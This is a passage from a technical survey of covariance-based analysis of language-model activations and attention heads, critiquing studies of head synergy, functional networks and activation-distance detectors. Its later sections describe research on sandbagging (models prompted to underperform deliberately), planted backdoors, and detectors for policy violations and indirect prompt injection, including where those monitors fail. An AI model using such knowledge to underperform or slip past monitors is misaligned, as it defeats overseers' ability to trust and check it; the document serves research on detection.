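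### One text at a time

All of these spectra pool tokens from many texts. A single text gives a much narrower spectrum, partly because the centred activations of 256 tokens span at most 255 directions. Pooling adds directions because different texts may vary along different directions and because their means differ. For example, if one text varies only along one axis and a second only along another, each has an effective rank of 1, but the pooled sample varies along at least two directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of text embeddings, therefore reports the participation ratio separately within prompts, between prompts and for the pooled sample, and notes that the first two do not add up to the third.

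Lee measured the spectra of single texts directly, but for attention scores rather than activations. For each head in five models, Lee took the table of scores between every query and every key in a 256-token passage, subtracted each row's mean, and computed the spectrum. The passages came from five books, including works by Dickens and Darwin. For the median head, 2 to 11 components held 90% of the variance, depending on the model. For WᵀQ·W_K, the matrix defined by the head's weights, 90% took 38 to 75 components.

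The number of components varied by at most about one from book to book. Lee concludes that the components change with every text, because the weights favour no particular directions. This is plausible, but Lee did not compare the directions found for different texts.

In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, LessWrong user tailcalled (2024) ran a small experiment that collected Llama3-8B's vectors for one short text from all layers and found their principal directions. The experiment then restricted what every layer could add to the residual stream to the n leading directions, and found the smallest n at which the model gave the text its original probability. That took 1,886 of 4,096 directions, or 46%.

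Across four texts, the overlap between any two of these subspaces was within about 1% of what chance predicts. Two random subspaces of 1,886 directions would share the equivalent of about 868 directions (1,886²/4,096). Over 1,291 texts that the model generated, each direction was used by about half of the texts or more. Tailcalled calls this a null result, having hoped to find directions reserved for particular subjects. Combining all layers may also have obscured differences that exist within a single layer.

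The two results are compatible because they use different thresholds. A few components can hold 90% of the variance in one text while the model still needs hundreds of weaker ones to predict that text equally well. The results therefore support the claim that a single text's variance is concentrated in a few directions, but not that the model uses only those directions.

### The dip in the middle layers

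The spectrum of a single text also changes with depth. Skean and colleagues computed the entropy of the eigenvalues for the tokens of one prompt at a time, without subtracting the mean, and found that it dips markedly in the middle layers of Pythia. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and grew during training. BERT, which reads text in both directions, showed little of it. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as a sign that models trained to predict the next token discard unneeded detail in their middle layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a similar dip in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

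Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, offer a simpler explanation: the first token has a massive activation. If M is the squared length of that activation and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the leading direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. In a 100-token prompt whose first activation is 50 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 2,500/2,599, or 96%, whatever the other 99 tokens are.

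In Llama3 8B, removing only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token kept the entropy between 0.4 and 0.5 in the layers where it normally drops to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations develop in more than one stage, and removing all of the stages eliminated the dip. This is strong evidence that the dip in uncentred single-prompt spectra comes mostly from one token, and it weakens the interpretation that the dip reflects the model summarising the text.

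### Token covariance maps

Eliasof tracked the token-by-token covariance matrices of single prompts ("token covariance maps") through the layers of 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families. The prompts came from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, with up to 120 questions from each. In 99.97% of the 19,880 prompt-model pairs, the effective rank of these matrices fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose again. In the late layers, blocks appeared linking the context to the answer options and the options to one another. Eliasof calls this pattern "compress-then-compare".

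The late blocks depend on the options, since replacing the options with placeholders of about the same length weakened the blocks but left the compression in place. The compression has little to do with choosing an answer, because the compressed layers were nearly the same when the model was told to inspect the options without selecting one.

Eliasof also tested whether the compressed layers matter for the answer. Keeping only the leading quarter of the token directions at the minimum lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points. But when he made a similar cut at each layer in turn, the cut that most disrupted the late blocks was within one layer of the minimum in only one of 12 settings. In another test, he replaced one option with a different text and copied only that option's activations into the original run. The model then preferred the replacement in about one example in ten.

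The minimum could have the same cause as the dip that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied. The position of the minimum hardly changes with the prompt's wording, and there the MLP lowers the effective rank while attention raises it, as expected if the MLP produces an outlier. Centring doesn't remove a single long activation. Eliasof also scaled each centred token to the same length, and a minimum inside the network still appeared in 91% of cases, but this control may not rule out an outlier. If the first activation is 1,000 times the usual length in a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is about ten times the usual length. Subtracting the mean gives all the other tokens the same large component, and scaling them afterwards makes them nearly identical. Dropping the first token before centring would be a cleaner test. The effects of changing the options don't depend on what causes the minimum.

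### Capacity, compression and meaning

A spectrum is good evidence about how much of the available space a layer uses on a given set of prompts. It can also expose redundancy, as when 39% of the directions account for nearly all of an attention output. Wang and colleagues used this redundancy to train sparse autoencoders, in which many features are "dead", meaning they never activate over ten million tokens. In an autoencoder with a million features, starting the features inside the leading directions and changing the optimiser cut the dead share from 87% to below 1%.

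But effective rank alone does not predict dead features well. In one set of autoencoders for Llama's residual stream, 46% of the features were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, even though the effective ranks were nearly equal (3,611 and 3,634).

Compression is harder to interpret because measures of it can track other properties, such as model size. Zang and colleagues started with a measure based on the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Across their 18 models, it tracked ability poorly but had a rank correlation of 0.935 with size. When they weighted each logarithm by its eigenvalue, which reduces the influence of tiny eigenvalues, the correlations were 0.430 with size and 0.917 with ability.

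A layer's spectrum does not show what its activations represent. Randomly reassigning the activations in a sample to different tokens would leave the covariance matrix, and therefore its spectrum, unchanged. Rotating all the activations would change the matrix but not the spectrum. Two layers can therefore have identical spectra and represent entirely different things.

Low variance also does not show that a direction contains no features. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the features of a trained autoencoder aligned with the subspace of lowest-variance directions in Llama's attention output. Of about 25,500 active features, none had a cosine above 0.15 with that subspace. They suggest that these directions may contain no features of their own, or that the signal there may be too weak for an autoencoder to learn.

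## Covariance between attention heads

The spectrum of an attention block's output does not show which heads produced the variance or whether their outputs vary together. Studying this requires a head-by-head matrix, in which each entry measures how strongly two heads' outputs covary.

### One number per head

The simplest method records the norm (length) of each head's output at every token, then computes the ordinary covariance or correlation between the norms of each pair of heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs, but each pair needs only one correlation. With 500 independent tokens, the standard error of a correlation is at most about 0.045.

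A high correlation does not mean that one head influences the other. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and cannot read each other's output at that token, so their correlation comes from the input they both read. Suppose some property of the token has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two heads' norms, and the heads have nothing else in common. The two norms then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Their partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of that property, is zero, but a researcher can compute it only if they have thought to measure the property.

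### From correlation to shared information

Several studies convert correlations into *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H is the entropy. For a Gaussian variable with variance σ², the entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²), and for a Gaussian pair the determinant of the covariance matrix takes the place of σ². The constants cancel, which leaves

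I(X; Y) = −½ ln(1 − r²)

At r = 0.8 this is −½ ln 0.36 = 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) At r = 0.5 it is 0.14 nats, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1.

The formula discards the sign of the correlation and the scale of both variables. It is exact only for Gaussian variables. For other variables, it summarises the linear part of the dependence and, like every pairwise statistic, misses dependence that appears only among three or more heads.

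### Comparing whole vectors

Canonical correlation analysis keeps the direction of each head's output, which a norm discards. The method finds the weighted sum of one head's coordinates and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the singular values of

S₁₁^(−½) S₁₂ S₂₂^(−½)

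where S₁₁ and S₂₂ are the two heads' own covariance matrices and S₁₂ is the covariance between them. For Gaussian activations, the mutual information between the vectors is −½ Σ ln(1 − ρ²).

Canonical correlation analysis does not require the two heads' coordinates to match, so it works on outputs before the projection. It cannot detect cancellation, because two heads that always write opposite vectors have canonical correlations of 1, as do two heads that always write the same vector.

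It also needs many samples, because the weights can fit noise. With 400 prompts and 20 directions per head, the largest canonical correlation between two unrelated heads would be about 0.44, by a random-matrix argument like the one that gives the Marchenko-Pastur range. Their estimated mutual information would be about half a nat, the same as for two norms with a true correlation of 0.8. The noise matters less when a study only ranks pairs and keeps the same number of directions for every head, because it then adds about the same amount to every pair's estimate.

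### Redundancy and synergy

Two heads can carry information about a third quantity Y in different ways. They may carry the same information (redundancy), one may carry something the other lacks (unique information), or the two together may carry something that neither carries alone (synergy). Partial information decomposition splits the total accordingly:

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Unq₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Unq₂

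I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

These three equations have four unknowns, so the researcher has to define one separately. A common choice, minimum mutual information (MMI), sets Red to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

Suppose X₁, X₂ and a noise term are independent, each with variance 1, and Y is their sum. Each source alone explains a third of Y's variance and provides 0.20 nats of information about Y. Together they explain two thirds and provide 0.55 nats. MMI therefore assigns 0.20 nats to redundancy, none to unique information and 0.35 nats to synergy. The redundancy is odd, since the two sources are independent. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note this property of MMI and add that the definition is standard for Gaussian variables but may not suit others.

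### The synergistic core

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (January 2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues used this decomposition to look for heads that combine information. They wrote ten prompts in each of six categories, from correcting grammar to writing empathetic dialogue. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt, and they recorded the norm of every head's output, before the projection, at each token.

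Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then analyzed the heads in pairs, with the two heads' norms at one token as the sources and their norms at the next token as the target. An extension of the method to time series sorts the information at both tokens into the four types, which gives 16 combinations. They kept two of these, synergy that remains synergy at the next token and redundancy that remains redundancy. They averaged each score over tokens, prompts and all of a head's partners, ranked the heads by each average, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

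Heads in the middle layers scored as relatively synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as relatively redundant. This held in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units were *experts* (alternative blocks, only a few of which the model uses for each token) rather than heads. The scores are ranks within a model, and the published curves rescale each model's layer averages to run from 0 to 1, so they show where the more synergistic heads are but don't measure how much synergy a model has.

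In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the earliest training checkpoints and formed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it. But each checkpoint generated its own text, so part of the change may come from differences in the text rather than in the weights.

Three further experiments tested whether the synergistic heads matter:

- **Ablation.** Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads in order of synergy and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved from the original ones. The predictions moved further than when they switched off heads in random order, in all four models tested. Here they did use the same text for both versions, the text that the intact model had written.
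- **Noise.** They added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads. Scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fell more than when they disturbed random heads, and least when they disturbed the redundant ones.
- **Training.** They trained half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, with five runs for each choice of half. Training the synergistic half beat training a random half by 1.4 standard deviations and the redundant half by 5.0. Supervised fine-tuning showed no significant difference.

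The gap to the random half understates the contrast, because a random half contains about half of the synergistic heads. All three experiments drew their random heads from the whole network, while the synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle. This is a weakness because middle-layer heads may matter more for reasons unrelated to synergy. A random set with as many heads from each layer as the synergistic set would have tested this.

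### Which estimator, and what it rewards

If the study treated the norms as Gaussian, its synergy scores are a function of a covariance matrix. Each pair of heads gives four variables (two norms now and two at the next token), and the total information is

½ ln(det S_now · det S_next / det S_all)

where S_all is the 4-by-4 covariance matrix and the other two are its 2-by-2 blocks. Six correlations determine everything.

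The paper does not state that it used this estimator. It names public code by Mediano and colleagues, and its formula for redundancy takes a minimum separately for each value of the target, which is not MMI. However, Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, a separate group, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), ran the public code on head norms with a Gaussian estimator, MMI and a delay of one token. The original study probably did the same, but neither paper confirms this.

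The choice matters because of how MMI behaves here. Neither group reports the following calculation, which needs only the definitions. The redundancy score is the smallest of the four mutual informations between one head now and one head at the next token. The synergy score adds and subtracts 16 such terms.

If two heads have independent norms, and each norm has a correlation of 0.8 with its own value at the next token, then each norm gives 0.51 nats of information about its own next value and none about the other's. The redundancy score is 0 and the synergy score is 1.02 nats, which is all the information the two norms give about their next values. Four of the other 14 terms are −0.51 nats each, so the terms still sum to 1.02. If the two norms are instead identical, the redundancy score is 0.51 nats and the synergy score is 0.

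Under this estimator, two heads can get a high synergy score without combining anything, as long as each head's norm changes gradually and independently of the other's. The middle-layer pattern could mean that heads there have more varied jobs than heads near the input and output, which would be interesting but is a weaker claim than that they integrate information. One check would be to pair one head's norms on one prompt with another head's norms on a different prompt. Any synergy that remains cannot come from the two heads working together.

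Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern using ten school mathematics questions from GSM8K. The synergistic region was in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, began earlier in Qwen3-4B, and was broader in Qwen3-14B. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing the most synergistic heads lowered accuracy most, removing random heads lowered it moderately, and removing the most redundant heads lowered it least. The study is a useful replication, but it uses the same norms, code and probably the same estimator as the original, so it doesn't help determine what the pattern means.

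### What pairwise synergy leaves out

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They studied heads and experts but not MLP blocks, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights. They call the norm a simplification that cannot capture the many dimensions of a head's output. They fine-tuned existing models rather than training any from scratch, and wrote their own prompts instead of using standard benchmarks.

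Riedl and Rosas, writing in October 2026, argue more broadly that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely for anyone to compare or dispute the claims. They propose that a system shows emergence only if its parts jointly carry information about a task-relevant outcome that no part carries alone. One of their main examples is the synergistic core, which they mostly endorse and describe as causally necessary for abilities that require integration. Their assessment is not independent, because their paper shares an author with the work on the core.

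Riedl and Rosas state that their scores reflect how common synergy is between pairs of heads, not among larger groups. The restriction is practical, since Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads but about 178 million triples. The number of terms in the decomposition also grows so fast that a full analysis becomes intractable at six variables. They add that theory does not dictate the choice of parts, target, time step or redundancy measure, so a claim of synergy holds only for the choices behind it.

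One of those choices does not fit well with their own criterion, because the target in the synergistic-core study was the two heads' norms at the next token, not a task outcome such as a correct answer. The link to tasks comes from the ablation, noise and training experiments, whose controls were not matched by layer.

### Small-world networks and reasoning

Other researchers borrow the idea of a *functional network* from brain imaging, where two regions are linked if their activity varies together. For attention heads, they compute a head-by-head similarity matrix, keep the strongest entries as links, and study the resulting graph. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for such networks among MLP neurons.

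Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, recorded each head's query vector, not its output, while a model answered 400 abstract reasoning questions. They averaged the queries over each answer, compared heads by canonical correlation, and linked the 25% most similar pairs. They then computed a small-world index,

(C / C_random) × (E / E_random)

C is the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a head are also neighbours of each other. E is the global efficiency, the average over pairs of heads of one divided by the number of steps between them. The comparison graphs have random links but give each head the same number of neighbours. When a quarter of all pairs have links, most random graphs connect nearly every pair within two steps, so an index well above 1 must come mainly from clustering.

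The index rose as prediction loss on the answers fell. The table gives the results on the easier of two sets of questions:

| Model | Loss per answer token | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.082 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.095 | 1.59 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.098 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.114 | 1.22 |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.138 | 1.19 |
| Llama3.2 1B | 0.169 | 0.92 |

The models are also in order of size, so the table cannot separate reasoning ability from parameter count or anything else that grows with it. Seven checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B avoid that problem because they are all the same size. On the harder questions, the index rose from 0.46 to 1.19 over training while the loss fell from 0.83 to 0.37. But almost everything about a model changes during training, and results varied widely between repeated runs. The reported standard deviation of the first checkpoint's index was 0.67, more than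 the index itself.

The similarity measure is itself biased towards heads that use more dimensions. For each head, Huang and colleagues kept enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, then summed a function of the canonical correlations. This sum grows with the number of directions even when the heads are unrelated. With 400 questions, the squared canonical correlations of two unrelated heads add up to about 25 if each head keeps 100 directions, but only about 6 if each keeps 50. Some links in the graph may therefore reflect how many dimensions the heads use rather than what they have in common.

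Huang and colleagues also used the graph to decide which weights to delete. They protected heads whose links were mostly within one community, a group of densely linked heads. With 70% of the weights deleted, Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was about 50, compared with 71 when every layer lost the same share. Most of the gain came from choosing how much to delete from each layer. Scores for individual heads did much worse on their own, so the result is better evidence that the graph identifies important layers than that it identifies important heads.

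### The same questions, answered honestly or badly

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately does badly on a test. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, an overlapping team (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) compared the head networks of four models under two prompts. One told the model to answer correctly, and the other gave it a reason to answer wrongly. Each model's weights and the 400 multiple-choice questions were the same under both prompts.

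They recorded each head's output, before the projection, at the last token of the prompt. They kept the same number of leading directions for every head, computed the Gaussian mutual information for every pair, and linked the top 25% of pairs. They found communities using a separate set of 400 questions under the honest prompt, then held them fixed. This prevents the honest network from looking better organised merely because the communities came from the same data.

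Their measure is the average share of all possible partners that a head links to inside its own community. Because every graph contains exactly a quarter of the possible links, dividing by 0.25 gives the percentage of links that fall within communities:

| Model | Honest | Honest, reworded | Underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 28.1 | 27.5 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.6 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
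| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.2 | 23.2 | 20.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.8 | 26.1 | 23.7 |

The table uses one community-finding algorithm, and the effect had the same direction in every model with three others. Across all 16 combinations, the underperforming prompt lowered the percentage by 1.2 to 6.6 points, while rewording the honest prompt changed it by at most 1.0. On Mistral and Qwen, telling the model to answer at random or to refuse changed it by less than a point. The result also held with two other similarity measures. One of them first transforms the activations to follow a Gaussian distribution, so outliers are unlikely to explain the effect.

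Niyigaba and colleagues describe this as reduced connectivity, but both graphs have the same number of links by construction. The strongest links are in different places. These graphs cannot show whether the heads vary together less overall when a model underperforms.

Zeroing the last-token outputs of the heads that lost the most links within their community raised accuracy under the underperforming prompt by more than the average of three kinds of random control, including sets with the same number of heads from each layer. On one general-knowledge benchmark, Mistral's accuracy rose from 24% to 53% and Qwen's from 27% to 65%, while zeroing random heads changed neither much. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points in the main comparison.

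A simpler explanation than reorganised computation is that these heads carry the instruction to underperform to the last token, and removing them stops it from affecting the output. Two findings fit this explanation. The three similarity measures led to different sets of heads, and removing any of the sets worked. In models trained to fail unless the prompt contained a password, where the prompt had no instruction to underperform, removing the selected heads added at most 1.4 points to what two simple prompting methods already achieved. Niyigaba and colleagues write that their methods do not establish a concrete causal relationship between the graphs and sandbagging.

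### An entropy ceiling at 500 samples

All of these studies depend on estimating how strongly two heads vary together, and an estimator can fail so badly that its output depends only on the sample size. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, May 2026) avoids the Gaussian assumption by turning each head's behaviour into a discrete symbol. For each of 500 GSM8K examples, the symbol is the sequence of positions the head attended to most strongly, one for every token. Bouchaffra counts how often each symbol occurs, estimates the entropies of single heads, pairs and triples, and combines them into interaction scores. The score for a pair is the mutual information, H₁ + H₂ − H₁₂.

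An entropy computed from counts has a ceiling. It is highest when all n samples differ, and then it equals ln n. For 500 samples, that is ln 500 = 6.2146. The symbols here are whole sequences, so two different mathematics problems will almost never produce the same one. If each head gives 500 different symbols, then H₁, H₂ and H₁₂ all equal ln 500, and the mutual information is

ln 500 + ln 500 − ln 500 = 6.2146

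Bouchaffra reports about 6.215 for nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer, and interprets it as high redundancy. But 6.215 is the ceiling, and two heads that attended to random positions independently would also score it. A few BERT pairs score 6.204, which fits this explanation because it is the value that results if four pairs of examples happen to share a symbol in one of the two heads.

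The scores for triples follow from the same ceiling, although the paper does not make this calculation. Write L for ln 500. With the sign that makes the pair score equal the mutual information, the triple score is

−(H₀₁₂ − H₀₁ − H₀₂ − H₁₂ + H₀ + H₁ + H₂)

In GPT-2's first layer, head 1 has a lower entropy than the others, which we can call h. Heads 0 and 2 are at or very near the ceiling, since their pair score is among the highest, at about 6.2. A joint entropy cannot be lower than that of any head in the group and cannot exceed L, so every group that includes head 0 or head 2 is at the ceiling too. The triple score becomes

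−(L − L − L − L + L + h + L) = −h

Bouchaffra reports −5.403 for this triple. The pair scores are consistent with this value, because pairing head 1 with a head at the ceiling gives h + L − L = h, and the lowest pair scores in that layer are about 5.4. An entropy of 5.403 corresponds to about 222 equally common symbols, so head 1's symbols repeat across examples more than the other heads' do. The triple score contains no information about how the three heads interact.

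More generally, when all the joint entropies are at the ceiling, the triple score is 2L − (H₀ + H₁ + H₂), which is negative whenever the three single entropies add up to more than 12.43. Bouchaffra found negative scores for every triple in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama and took them as evidence of higher-order redundancy, but at this sample size, heads with varied attention patterns would produce negative scores even without such redundancy.

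A shuffling test would have exposed the problem. Pairing head 1's symbol for each example with head 2's symbol for a different, randomly chosen example removes any real dependence, but the score here would stay at about 6.2. The Gaussian formula works much better with the same number of samples because it estimates one correlation instead of a distribution over thousands of possible symbols. For two unrelated norms and 500 independent samples, it gives about 0.001 nats on average.

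The ceiling also changes the meaning of Bouchaffra's importance score, which adds a head's own entropy to half the sum of its pair scores. For a head in GPT-2 with entropy h and 11 partners at the ceiling, the score is h + 5.5h = 6.5h, so it ranks heads by how varied their attention patterns are. This ranking can still be useful, since a head that attends to the same positions in every example may be doing little. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity on GSM8K from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for removing random heads. At removal rates up to about 12%, removing random heads sometimes gave lower perplexity.

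## Flagging unusual states

A covariance matrix can also help show whether a new activation is unusual. Researchers estimate a mean and covariance from reference prompts, then measure how far a new prompt's activation lies from the mean, scaled by the covariance. They flag the prompt if this distance exceeds a threshold. Researchers have tried to detect policy violations, hidden instructions, backdoors and false answers this way, with results ranging from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

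### Distance after whitening

Let uᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the reference covariance S. A new activation x deviates from the mean m by cᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − m) along uᵢ. The reference activations have a standard deviation of √λᵢ in that direction, so yᵢ = cᵢ/√λᵢ gives the deviation in standard deviations. The vector y of all these numbers is the whitened activation. Its squared length is

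‖y‖² = Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ = (x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m)

The second step holds because S⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as S, with eigenvalues 1/λᵢ. The right-hand side is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so it equals the ordinary squared length after whitening.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5, giving (1, 0) and (0, 4), so the Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. If the activations are Gaussian, their density is proportional to exp(−D²/2), where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so the density at the first point is about 1,800 times the density at the second.

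In many dimensions, even ordinary activations are far from the mean. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so with 4,096 coordinates its mean is 4,096 and its standard deviation is about 91. A shift of t standard deviations along one direction adds about t² to D², so it takes a shift of about 16 to raise D² three standard deviations above its mean. With only 15 directions, a shift of about 4 is enough. Dropping directions therefore makes shifts in the remaining ones easier to detect, but shifts in the dropped directions can no longer be detected.

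### A detector for policy violations

Rachmil and colleagues used this distance to check whether conversations follow an organisation's rules. One rule, for example, lets an assistant grant discounts of up to 15% on request but forbids it to reveal the maximum. Their main test set, DynaBench, contains conversations in twelve categories, each labelled compliant or violating. The method has six steps:

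1. For each category, GPT-4o writes 100 examples based on the rules, with compliant and violating replies. Four fifths go into a reference set and one fifth into a calibration set.
2. A frozen model reads the compliant examples in the reference set, together with the policy, and the researchers record the last token's activation at every layer.
3. They compute a mean and covariance for each layer and whiten the 15 leading directions.
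4. The score of an activation is the length of the resulting vector of 15 numbers.
5. Using the calibration set, they choose the layer that best separates compliant from violating examples. They set the threshold that maximises the share of violations caught minus the share of compliant examples flagged.
6. For a new conversation, the detector picks the category whose mean activation is closest by cosine and applies that category's layer, whitening and threshold.

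DynaBench's conversations were already written, so the model that reads them is not the one that wrote them. The table gives F1 scores for five reading models and for the alternatives:

| Method | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0 |
| Whitening | Qwen3-8B | 78.4 |
| Whitening | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6 |
| Whitening | Gemma-2-9B | 75.2 |
| Whitening | Mistral-7B | 66.8 |
| Linear probe, one per category | Qwen3-8B | 44.7 |
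| Linear probe, all categories | Qwen3-8B | 63.8 |
| Language model as judge | GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 |
| Language model as judge | Qwen3-8B | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuned detector | DynaGuard-8B | 73.1 |
| Fine-tuned detector | LlamaGuard-3 | 20.9 |

The highest score, 86.0, comes from the best of five reading models. The probes ran on Qwen3-8B, so the fair comparison is the 78.4 scored with that model against the probes' 44.7 and 63.8, which is still a large gap. Each per-category probe fit 4,096 weights to at most 160 examples, and the probe trained on all twelve categories did better, so a shortage of data probably explains much of the gap. A probe restricted to the same 15 numbers would be a stricter test of whether modelling only compliant behaviour helps.

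Text meant to confuse the checker lowered the detector's F1 by 4%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o-mini and 21% for DynaGuard-8B. But the detector wrongly flagged 14% to 16% of compliant conversations in the four largest categories, which make up 70% of the test set, and 41% for rules on medical privacy.

Rachmil and colleagues also compared their score with a plain Mahalanobis distance, which scored 67.2 on Qwen2.5-7B against 82.2 for theirs. (The 82.2 differs from the 86.0 above, presumably because the setup differed.) They credit the gain to whitening and dimensionality reduction together, but the two scores are identical when the detector keeps every direction, so the gain must come from dropping directions.

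### What stands behind each matrix

Each category's covariance comes from at most 80 activations, or about 40 if the 100 examples count compliant and violating replies separately. For Llama, at least 4,017 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are therefore zero. By the threshold for visible directions given earlier, a direction needs about eight times the typical variance to show up in 80 independent activations, so some of the 15 directions may be largely noise. However, F1 on Llama varied only between 72.4 and 76.7 as the number of directions went from 10 to 50. Raising the sample from 100 to 750 examples per category increased F1 from 75.6 to 79.1.

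Estimating the covariance from so few activations inflates its leading eigenvalues, which also distorts the scores. If the activations were pure noise with variance 1, 80 of them would give a leading eigenvalue of about 66, and a new activation's whitened component in that direction would be about an eighth of its usual size in the reference set. The effect is smaller for real activations because they have some strong directions, but new compliant conversations would still score lower than the ones used to estimate the matrix. A threshold based on the reference scores would then miss violations. Setting it from separate calibration examples avoids this.

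The labels in the calibration set also determine which layer the detector uses for each category. On Llama, AUROC peaked at 0.93 in an early layer for information leaks and at 0.98 in a late layer for transactions. With ten examples of each kind, however, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of 0.13, so a poor layer can easily look like the best of 32. Choosing the layer this way can make the detector worse, but it can't inflate the results, because the test conversations are separate.

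The labels matter most when the conversations change. Rachmil and colleagues tested 50 recorded runs of an AI agent handling airline bookings, half of which contained violations. The score separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but the old threshold gave an F1 of only 0.67, the same as flagging every run. Resetting the threshold with 14 labelled runs raised the F1 to 0.86.

The grouping of the reference prompts mattered about as much. A single covariance matrix for all twelve categories gave an F1 of 0.67, four broader groups gave 0.82, and twelve separate matrices gave 0.75. Pooling all the categories adds the differences between them to the covariance, so a violation in one category can fall within the range that the others span. Splitting too finely leaves too few activations to estimate each matrix well.

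### Strong or weak directions

Keeping the 15 strongest directions assumes that violations show up there. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) argue instead that the clearest anomalies are in coordinates that hardly vary on clean prompts, where a small shift is many standard deviations.

Their detector reads the prompt's last token and takes the difference between its activations at each pair of neighbouring layers. It standardizes each coordinate of these differences with its mean and standard deviation over 200 clean prompts, using no bad examples, and computes the length of each standardized difference. This is a Mahalanobis distance with the diagonal estimate of the covariance, and it gives one number per layer, 28 to 48 in all. A second Mahalanobis distance, with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, combines these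 numbers. This step can use more than the diagonal because 200 examples give a much better covariance estimate in 48 dimensions than in 4,096.

Min and colleagues tested the detector on models with planted backdoors, which misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. On average, 0.9% of triggered attacks still succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B and 9.4% on Llama-3-8B. The Llama average drops to 4.2% without one model that misbehaved even on clean prompts. The detector flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of clean prompts on average, although its threshold was set to flag 10%. This may be because the calibration prompts were also used to estimate the coordinate means and variances, which makes their own distances slightly too short.

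The two detectors detect different things, and neither paper tests the other's choice of directions on its own task. The conflict may also be smaller than it seems, because a low-variance coordinate isn't the same as a low-variance eigenvector.

### Correlations that do not transfer

The diagonal distance ignores correlations, which loses information on familiar prompts but can help on unfamiliar ones. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this on attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads for its user, such as emails. Their features are attention shares, not activations. For each attention head, they divide the final token's attention to the user's instruction by its attention to the instruction and the data combined, which gives 336 numbers per prompt in Qwen2-1.5B.

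Their classifier, AttnDA, gives each head a weight and adds up the weighted features. It computes the weights much as Mohammad and Bayazıt computed their harm directions, from the difference between the class means and the inverse of a regularised covariance. Unlike a distance from a reference mean, this classifier needs labelled attacks. Kawasaki and Lee trained it on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks, and tested it on held-out AgentDojo prompts and three other datasets. The scores are AUROC:

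| Covariance | AgentDojo | deepset | LLMail-Inject | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Within each layer only | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Diagonal | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| None | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

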